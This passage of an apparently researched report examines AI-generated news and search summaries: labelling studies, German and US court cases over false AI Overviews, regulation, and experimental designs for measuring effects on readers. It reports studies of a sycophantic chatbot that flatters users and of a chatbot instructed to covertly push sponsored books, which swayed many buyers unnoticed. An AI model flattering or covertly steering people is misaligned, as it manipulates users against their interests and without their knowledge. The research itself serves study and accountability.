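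*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* warns that labelling some text may also lead readers to assume unlabelled text is human-written and trust it more, even when it is inaccurate. Readers could make this mistake with Google's Discover headlines, because the AI notice appeared only after a tap.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a later experiment that tested labels on a chatbot. All 2,610 participants talked to a sycophantic AI system, meaning one that tends to flatter people and agree with them. They were divided into four groups. One group saw no label. The other three each saw a different banner, which stayed above the conversation throughout. The first banner said that the system was an AI, the second that it was sycophantic, and the third that it was sycophantic and what effect this could have.

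The plain AI banner made no significant difference to how people saw the system, with every effect size (*d*) below 0.08. If the groups were of equal size, chance could easily produce differences of up to about 0.11, so the experiment could have missed a small effect but not a large one. The two stronger banners made people rate the AI as less objective and of lower quality, but had little effect on how far people followed its advice.

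This result is discouraging for Apple's line of text, which is most like the plain banner and which people spend much less time reading. But people may find it easier to dismiss a headline about a stranger than advice from a chatbot that agrees with them, which is unusually pleasant to accept.

In a smaller study, *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants gave 378 ratings of paragraphs of advice that came with different disclaimers. Trust averaged 3.94 out of 5 and was generally high whatever the disclaimer. Participants reported that the disclaimers had a moderate influence on them, averaging 3.25, so people's own accounts of whether a warning works may be unreliable. Generally high trust doesn't by itself support the title's stronger claim that disclaimers create overconfidence, because that would require trust to be higher with a disclaimer than without one.

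These experiments mostly asked for ratings and opinions, so they provide little evidence about whether a label leads anyone to open the source. Participants also had far more time than people have when reading a lock-screen notification.

### Showing the evidence instead

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested a different kind of help for people judging whether AI-generated answers were true. They used a source document alone, the document plus passages picked out by a tool called TopK, or the document plus an explanation written by a language model. The explanation made people rely on the AI's answers more than with the document alone. TopK made them rely on the answers less, and they tended to reject too many.

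The researchers conclude that there are effective ways to help people verify answers. However, the explanation raised people's trust in the AI that had written the answers, even though they trusted the explanation itself no more than the passages. This is a concern for designers, because adding more AI-written text beside a summary could make the summary's errors more convincing.

For Apple, the source passage would be the original alert, which is already on the phone. For Google, it would be the sentence on the cited page that supports each claim, much like the text that featured snippets used to quote. If no such sentence existed, as with many of the claims that Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery audited, readers would see that the cited page didn't support the claim. The passage only helps people who look at it, so it works best when it is visible without another tap.

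### Whom do readers blame?

The BBC surveyed 2,000 people in the United Kingdom about news from AI assistants. According to Press Gazette, 36% said that AI providers should ensure the accuracy of responses, and 31% said that the government or regulators should set and enforce rules. The survey also shows why publishers worry, since 23% said that news providers should be responsible for content associated with their name, even when the mistake came from an AI summary.

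The BBC concludes that an error can reduce trust in the outlet named beside it. That is likely, but opinions about who should be responsible don't measure loss of trust. To measure it, researchers would have to show some people a false summary with the BBC's name on it and others an accurate one, then compare how much each group trusted the BBC.

Jean Philip De Tender, deputy director general of the European Broadcasting Union, which represents public broadcasters, said of errors by AI assistants that "when people don't know what to trust, they end up trusting nothing at all" (EBU, 2025). The research he was presenting counted mistakes in assistants' answers, so it is stronger evidence for his claim that errors are widespread than for his prediction that people will end up trusting nothing.

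Both studies covered assistants that people consult for answers, not notifications. According to figures cited by the EBU, 7% of online news consumers get news from such assistants, as do 15% of those under 25. People could easily assign blame differently for notifications. A summary under the BBC's icon looks more like the BBC's own work than a chatbot's answer does, but the line naming Apple Intelligence should shift some of the blame to Apple. It is unknown which effect is stronger.

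### What critics want done

Most of the proposed remedies came up during the disputes over Apple's summaries and Google's headlines.

| Remedy | Who backs it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove news summaries | Reporters Without Borders, National Union of Journalists | Readers lose the accurate summaries too |
| Give publishers control over use of their work | EBU and BBC | A publisher's consent doesn't make a summary accurate |
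| Show the original headline | Jim Fisher of PCMag | One headline can't cover a group of stories |
| Have a person review each summary | Simon Willison | Nobody can review text that a phone writes for its owner |
| Add a label and a way to report errors | Apple | People report only the errors they notice |

Human review is more practical for some products than others. Google could have an editor approve a Discover headline, because many people see the same one. Apple's summaries differ from phone to phone, and the wording of an AI Overview changes almost every time.

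Showing the original headline works better for Apple than for Google. A phone could show the newest alert in a stack as the publisher wrote it, with a count of the others. The owner would see less of the news at a glance, but every word would come from an editor.

In their joint report on AI assistants, the EBU and BBC call for publishers to have more control over whether and how assistants use their content. According to Engadget's *Judge dismisses lawsuits claiming Google's AI Overviews siphon web traffic*, Google already lets publishers keep pages out of AI Overviews and still appear in ordinary results, although those that do so by blocking extracts lose the description under their link. Opting out protects a publisher from having its articles misquoted, but it doesn't help people and companies whom an overview describes falsely. If reliable newspapers withdraw, the model may have to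 draw on worse sources.

### The companies' case

After the Munich ruling, Google defended its overviews by saying that the vast majority give correct information and that it designed them to reflect what is on the web, according to mobiFlip's *Google haftet für falsche Aussagen in der KI-Übersicht*. Oumi's 91% accuracy figure is compatible with the first claim, even though its questions were unusually hard. The second claim is weaker, because auditors often found statements that the cited pages don't contain.

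Google told CJR that its experiment with headlines in search results was meant to help people find and visit relevant pages by matching titles more closely to their queries. An editor writes one headline for everybody, so matching helps when an article answers a question that its headline doesn't mention, but it doesn't require a model to generate new wording.

Apple relied more on user choice, stressing that its summaries were optional. That is a fair answer to users who dislike the summaries, but not to Mangione or the BBC, who couldn't turn them off on other people's phones.

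There is also a case against making companies pay for every mistake. The law firm Grünecker argues in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) that broad liability could encourage overly restrictive moderation. Google might stop showing overviews about any company that has attracted complaints, including accurate overviews that would have warned customers about a fraud.

### The Munich ruling

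On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publishing house together with "Betrugsmasche", German for "fraud scheme". Google did not dispute that its autocomplete suggested this search to people who typed the company's name. The resulting overview claimed that the publisher was known for disreputable business practices. According to PPC Land, the overview also listed the features of the alleged fraud and had a section headed "what you can do".

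The publisher and a subsidiary argued that the overview had confused them with unrelated companies. The court found that none of the cited pages linked them to those companies. This is the same fault as merging two alerts, and here it produced a claim that a real business lured customers into subscription traps.

The publishers sent Google a legal warning about the error by letter and email on 2 February, and Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address. They then used its online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews stated that the publisher should not be confused with the dubious company, so a correction was evidently possible.

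On 28 May, the court prohibited Google from repeating most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. German law treats an ordinary search engine as an indirect participant, liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the court instead held Google directly liable because an overview restructures its sources into a new text and contains statements that appear in none of them.

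The court gave two further reasons. First, judges have spared search engines a general duty to monitor results because the internet would be unusable without them, but people can manage without overviews. Second, if a false claim appears only in the overview, its victim can't sue the cited websites, so nobody is responsible unless Google is.

Google replied that users could see the AI label and check the links. PPC Land reports that the court answered with the "Titelseitenleser", German media law's term for a person who reads only the front page. A newspaper can't excuse a false headline by correcting it further down in the article, and the court applied the same rule to overviews. Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability* adds that the court thought the summaries would be pointless if users had to check every answer.

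The court's view of how readers behave fits Pew's data, in which people opened one of an overview's first three sources on about 1% of visits. This weakens a defence that depends on readers checking those sources.

The title of Android Authority's *Court actually holds Google responsible for everything AI Overviews get wrong* (2026) overstates the ruling. The court protected two companies' reputations against specific false statements. This kind of law doesn't cover many factual errors, such as the wrong opening year for a museum or most bad health advice, because they harm nobody's reputation. The injunction is also preliminary. Google considers the errors narrow and plans to appeal, according to a Reuters report cited in TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*.

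### Do other German courts agree?

Vetrugno sees German courts converging. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could in principle be liable for a false overview, but rejected the claim because the text, which was about a medical procedure, was not false when read in full. The same month, a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication. In May 2026, a higher court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

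His list omits a decision that points the other way. On 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich ruling, a regional court in Berlin rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI-generated search results. According to Grünecker, the judges held that users understand such text as a summary of other people's websites, and that the search company merely provides the technical framework.

The two results are compatible, since using a trademark and making a false accusation raise different legal questions. But the courts disagree about what readers think they are looking at. Researchers could test this by asking people who had just read an overview whose statement it was. Xu and colleagues suspect that many users don't realise a machine wrote it. If they are right, many users are not as well informed as the reader the Berlin court had in mind.

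### Lawsuits in the United States

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024. According to its complaint, former customers said they had learned from Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. PPC Land reports that the attorney general had never sued Wolf River. He had sued other solar companies, and Google's software seems to have attributed their alleged misconduct to Wolf River, much as it did with the publisher in Munich.

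The company and four of its officers sued Google for defamation in March 2025 over the AI Overview and autocomplete suggestions. Minnesota Lawyer's *Solar firm sues Google over AI-generated false claims* (2025) reports a claimed loss of hundreds of thousands of dollars in contracts. In a later letter, the company claimed more than $24 million in damages.

Google had moved the case from state to federal court, but in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's courts. The judge ruled that Google had acted too late, because the letter had already shown that a federal court could hear the case (Mealey's, *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says*, 2026). The ruling did not decide whether Google had defamed anyone. If the customers' accounts prove accurate, the case will be unusually direct evidence of the harm a false overview can cause, since people rarely explain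 why they cancelled a contract.

Another case has gone further but concerns a chatbot. Conservative activist Robby Starbuck says that Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, spread false accusations of sexual assault against him. On 24 July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss his claim, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). She relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later, so her decision gives Wolf River little guidance on whether an overview counts as Google's own statement.

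### What regulators have done

The European Commission opened a formal investigation into Google's AI content practices in December 2025. According to PPC Land, the investigation is about lost traffic and payment to publishers, so it could change who controls the source material without setting any standard for accuracy. Xu and colleagues note that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has also targeted AI Overviews.

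American publishers have so far failed to win more control through competition law. On 30 September 2026, Judge Amit Mehta dismissed lawsuits by the education company Chegg and the magazine publisher Penske Media, which accused Google of forcing them to allow overviews of their content to stay in its search results. The Business Times' *Google wins dismissal of Chegg, Penske Media lawsuits over AI overviews* describes him as "not unsympathetic" to publishers but reports that he considered the economic harm from innovation a matter for legislators.

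Apple's summaries could fall under the European Union's AI Act. AI Forensics, which found the social biases in Apple's on-device model, argues that the model is large enough to count as general-purpose AI. It also argues that the model's reach could put it in the "systemic risk" category, which has stricter duties. The Decoder adds that Apple has not signed the EU's voluntary code of practice and benefits from a two-year transition period.

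The argument about reach is reasonable, because a small bias repeated on hundreds of millions of devices can do more harm than a large one in a product that few people use. But a regulator would have to agree, because the Act presumes systemic risk only for models whose training took enormous computing power, and a model small enough for a phone is unlikely to qualify that way. The transition period applies to models already on the market when the rules took effect, so it may not cover the new ones Apple announced in June 2026.

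Even a successful argument would do little to help someone a summary had described wrongly. LG München I held that the parts of the Act that apply so far give an injured party only the right to complain to a supervisory authority, on top of any claims national law already allows.

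## How can the effect on readers be measured?

The surest way to measure a summary's effect is to compare the beliefs of people who saw it with those of people who didn't. Most published figures, however, come from easier measurements of the text or of what people click.

### What the usual measures miss

One of the benefit summaries in the experiment by Xu, Dash and colleagues praised raw milk and left out the dangers described elsewhere on the page. The table shows how four common measures would apply to that summary.

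| Measure | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy test | False claims about health | The stress on benefits |
| Claim-support audit | Claims that aren't on the page | The dangers on the page that the summary left out |
| Satisfaction survey | Faults that readers noticed | Errors and gaps that nobody noticed |
| Click count | Whether people opened a result | What they believed, with or without a click |

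The summary drew only on the results on the page, so it would probably have passed an audit of whether its sources supported its claims. Checking how much of the source the summary covered might have caught the dangers it left out. But any 100-word text leaves out most of its source, so somebody has to decide which omissions matter.

Participants who had read a summary trusted the benefit and harm versions about equally and were about equally willing to keep the feature, but they found the harm summaries somewhat more useful. A company that tracked only these ratings would also miss that the two versions had pushed attitudes in opposite directions, and might conclude that it should write more harm summaries.

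Clicks are an even less direct measure of what readers believe. Before their Chrome experiment, Agarwal and Sen registered four main outcomes, which were clicks, time on the search page, how far people scrolled, and time on the pages they opened. These are sensible measures of what publishers lose, but if one person reads a correct date in an overview and another reads a false one, and neither clicks, their records look the same.

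### A test for text that people glance at

Researchers could test whether "Council votes to close library", the invented summary that left out the reopening in June, makes people think the closure is permanent. Published experiments already contain most of what they would need to design the test.

Researchers can start by choosing at random who sees the summary. Agarwal and Sen used software to assign each person to a group when they joined, then checked that the groups were similar in age, sex, trust in AI and earlier use of Google.

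The control group should get the same information without the summary. Xu, Dash and colleagues did this by showing all participants the same 12 results. In a test with a mock lock screen, the control group would see the original alerts. If it saw a blank screen instead, researchers would measure the effect of hearing about the library at all.

Exposure should last a few seconds, and existing experiments are least realistic in this respect. Participants in the search experiment looked at the page for about a minute and a half, much longer than people usually look at a locked phone. Researchers could show the mock screen for three seconds, preferably while the participant is busy with another task.

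Participants shouldn't need to click anything. Xu, Dash and colleagues defend their unclickable results partly by arguing that people often come across such text without looking for it. A static picture is fairly realistic for a lock screen, but for a search page the researchers should add a version with working links, because some readers would check the summary and change their minds.

Questions about readers' beliefs should not draw attention to the summary. For example, researchers could ask "When do you expect Norwood's library to reopen?" among questions about other stories. In the search experiment, participants gave their views on raw milk or fluoride before they answered any questions about AI summaries.

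Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) took a more direct approach in *First Impressions*. They showed 278 people a description of an Amazon product, then an AI summary of its reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in either order. Participants answered the same two questions about the product after each stage. Their attitudes moved toward the AI summary by an average of 0.64 points on a five-point scale.

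This design shows how much each text changed the same person's attitude. However, repeating a question right after showing someone new text suggests to them that their answer should change, so 0.64 is probably too high for ordinary reading. Even so, participants' attitudes stayed the same about half the time when they saw the summary.

The statistical model from the same experiment implies that an AI summary moved attitudes by about 0.89 points when it came before the reviews and 0.39 points when it came after them. Notification summaries and most AI Overviews appear before the material they summarize, which is a reason to test them in that position.

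The researchers should ask about belief before they ask whether people noticed a summary, because the question about noticing reveals the study's purpose. Xu, Dash and colleagues asked, "Did the search results you saw earlier contain an AI Summary?" People who answered yes then said whether they had read it or skipped it.

Finally, the researchers should test people again some days later. The search experiment had only one session. Research on how long corrections to false headlines last shows that repeat tests are practical. More than 90% of Agarwal and Sen's participants also answered a survey after two weeks, although it asked about their experience of searching, not facts. Ideally, half the participants would take only the later test, because answering a question once helps people remember the answer.

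### Can a summary influence people who don't notice it?

Readers who don't notice an AI summary can't heed its label, and those who don't notice its slant have no reason to look for the other side. Those who don't realise that it changed their minds won't report the change in a survey.

The evidence on the first kind is weaker than it looks. The results of the search experiment held up without the 387 participants who were wrong about whether their page had contained an AI summary. This shows that summaries influenced people who knew they had seen one, but the paper doesn't report separately on people who missed the summary.

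Too few people may have missed the summaries for a reliable comparison with everyone else. If the wrong answers were spread evenly over the five groups, about 155 people missed a benefit summary and another 155 missed a harm summary. People who overlook a summary may also be less attentive in general, which would make the comparison unfair. A better experiment would randomly vary how visible the AI label is.

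The clearest results on slant come from shopping. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested 2,012 frequent readers, who chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the chatbot only put those books first, 26.8% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when it had instructions to persuade.

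Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Only 22.3% of those who used the persuasive chatbot reported any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books it had promoted.

These figures give a minimum for how many people the chatbot swayed without their noticing. Persuasion raised the number choosing a sponsored book by about 34 in every 100. Even if all 22 in every 100 who noticed bias were among those 34, about 12 others changed their choice without noticing it. The true number is probably higher, since some people surely noticed the bias and resisted it.

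Unlike a one-line news summary, a chatbot instructed to sell can answer objections and adapt to the customer, who has chosen to consult it. The result shows that people can fail to notice a strong influence, but it does not show that brief summaries influence readers strongly.

*First Impressions* is closer to the subject, because its AI summaries were short paragraphs placed beside the material they summarised. Participants consistently rated customers' reviews as more helpful than the summaries, but Wang and colleagues found that they often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. Helpfulness isn't quite the same as influence, though, since a person can reasonably find a summary less helpful than the reviews and still have formed a first opinion from it.

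People also misjudge their own susceptibility because they accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them, which *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* calls the "third-person effect". If that holds for news summaries, asking "Did this summary influence you?" is nearly useless. Researchers have to measure influence by comparing groups, and use the question about noticing only to learn what kind of influence it was.

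Unnoticed influence isn't always bad. A reader can learn an accurate fact from a summary and forget the summary, just as most people can't say where they learned most of what they know.

### Frameworks for evaluating AI persuasion

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 proposed ways to evaluate how AI systems influence people, but designed them for text on its own or for systems that people consult.

Alessa and colleagues offer a framework of the first kind. It measures changes of tone and whether a summary relies more on the start of its source than on the middle. They cut each source into thirds and calculated how similar the summary was to each. They counted a summary as biased if its similarity to the first third exceeded its similarity to the middle third by more than 0.05, on a scale where 1 means the closest match. Depending on the model, 4.0% to 6.1% of the news interview summaries met that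 condition.

An auditor could apply these measures to a notification summary as easily as to a requested one, provided the original alerts were available. But the researchers assume that a change of framing affects the reader, which still needs to be tested. Pastorino and Moosavi's benchmark has a similar limitation. It records whether a summary has a frame but not which one, so it can't predict which way the summary would sway readers.

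Salvi and colleagues instead measure three outcomes in people: whether they chose a sponsored product, whether they kept it rather than take a dollar, and whether they detected the bias. Their experiment doesn't cover unrequested text, since every participant was shopping and knew they were using a search engine or chatbot.

Researchers could adapt all three outcomes to a news summary by recording whether readers accept its claim, whether they would bet a dollar on it, and whether they noticed the summary. The bet is the most valuable addition, because most experiments on summaries rely on ratings with no money at stake. In the shopping experiment, the persuasive chatbot's customers kept their books about as often as other people did. After they learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept them fell by only about five percentage points.

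That experiment gives another reason to be cautious about satisfaction surveys. Chatbot users rated their experience higher than search engine users did, even when the chatbot was steering them.

### How many people does a test need?

The number depends mainly on the size of the effect that the researchers hope to detect. They usually want 80% power, meaning that if the effect is real, the experiment has an 80% chance of finding it. They also test at the 5% level, so that if there is no effect, they have a 5% chance of wrongly reporting one. For two groups of equal size:

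people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² = about 15.7 ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because *d* is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. The last column allows for 30% of participants not taking a second test, but the 30% is an invented figure.

| Effect size (*d*) | People per group | Recruits per group if 30% drop out |
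|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 250 | 360 |
| 0.20 | 390 | 560 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 2,240 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 9,000 |

Xu, Dash and colleagues planned for 400 people per group to detect an effect of 0.20, which agrees with the table. Their estimate for the effect of benefit summaries on policy views was only 0.04. They would have needed about 9,800 people per group to detect an effect that small reliably, so we can't tell from their result whether the effect exists.

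Small studies often miss small effects and tend to overestimate the ones they detect. Suppose the true effect is 0.10 standard deviations and each group has 50 people. The experiment then has only about an 8% chance of a significant result. To be significant, the measured effect would have to be at least 0.39, about four times the true effect. If journals publish mainly significant results, their readers will think the effect is far larger than it is.

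Researchers can get more from a small sample by questioning each person several times. Wang and colleagues had each participant rate four products at three stages, and planned the study to detect a medium-sized effect. Repeated questioning works less well for news, because after the first question about a story, participants know what to look for.

Even an effect of 0.05 standard deviations could decide a close referendum. If opinion on a question follows a bell curve and divides evenly, a shift of that size would carry about two people in every 100 across the midpoint. If ten million people read the summary, that is 200,000 people.

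The total builds up like this only if the summaries slant the same way. They are more likely to do so when one company's model writes them all than when thousands of editors do, although the slant of AI Overviews may vary along with their wording. The shift may also fade before anyone votes.

Making a large test resemble real reading is harder than paying for it. Xu, Dash and colleagues paid participants a dollar each for a survey that typically took under five minutes. At that rate, two groups of 6,300 people would cost $12,600 before the recruitment platform's fees.

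### The missing experiment

No published study has hidden or shown real summaries at random and then tested what people knew and thought. Agarwal and Sen came closest with an extension that hid real overviews, but their final survey covered people's search experience and attitudes to AI, not the subjects they had searched for.

Another team could extend the study by saving the text of every overview, including the hidden ones. Some days after each search, both groups would answer the same questions about its subject. The difference between their answers would show what people learned from accurate overviews and how many people the wrong ones misled, compared with the ordinary results alone.

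The effect is harder to measure because people search for different things. Suppose one participant in ten searches for a given topic during the study, and an overview shifts those people's attitudes by 0.25. To get 250 of them in each group, the researchers would have to recruit 2,500 people per group. If they compared everyone, including the nine in ten who did not search for the topic, the average effect would shrink to 0.025 and they would need about 25,000 per group.

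Agarwal and Sen had fewer than 400 people in each of their main groups. That was plenty for measuring clicks, since each person contributed dozens of searches. Their registered plan estimated that about 125 people per group would be enough to detect a five-point change in clicks. But each person gives only one answer when asked for an opinion about fluoride, so groups of the same size provide much less data on opinions.

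Researchers would also have to find the errors. The two main groups made 29,423 searches that triggered an overview, too many to check by hand. Software could pick out suspicious overviews for people to check, but the experiment would then measure only the effect of errors that software can recognise.

Privacy is a serious obstacle, because searches reveal illnesses, debts and worries that people have told nobody about. Agarwal and Sen asked participants to let the extension run even in private browsing windows, and it checked their previous 20 days of browsing to see whether they qualified. Participants consented, but a test of belief would also ask them questions based on their searches. Some would reasonably refuse, and those who agreed might be less private and search for different things.

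Hiding or showing Google's own overviews is easier to defend than planting false ones, because the researchers add no errors. But if the extension recorded dangerous advice about a drug, warning the participant would spoil that part of the experiment, and keeping quiet for a week to see whether the false belief lasted would be indefensible. Xu, Dash and colleagues corrected false claims at the end of their single session, but researchers running a delayed test can't correct them that early. They could exclude medical and financial emergencies, but then they would learn nothing about the errors that matter most.

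Notification summaries are even harder to study because an outside researcher's app can't rewrite other apps' iPhone alerts. Researchers could randomly assign some volunteers to turn summaries off, but the volunteers would know which group they were in. Apple could run the experiment properly by randomly switching summaries on or off for consenting users, while independent researchers wrote the questions and kept the answers.
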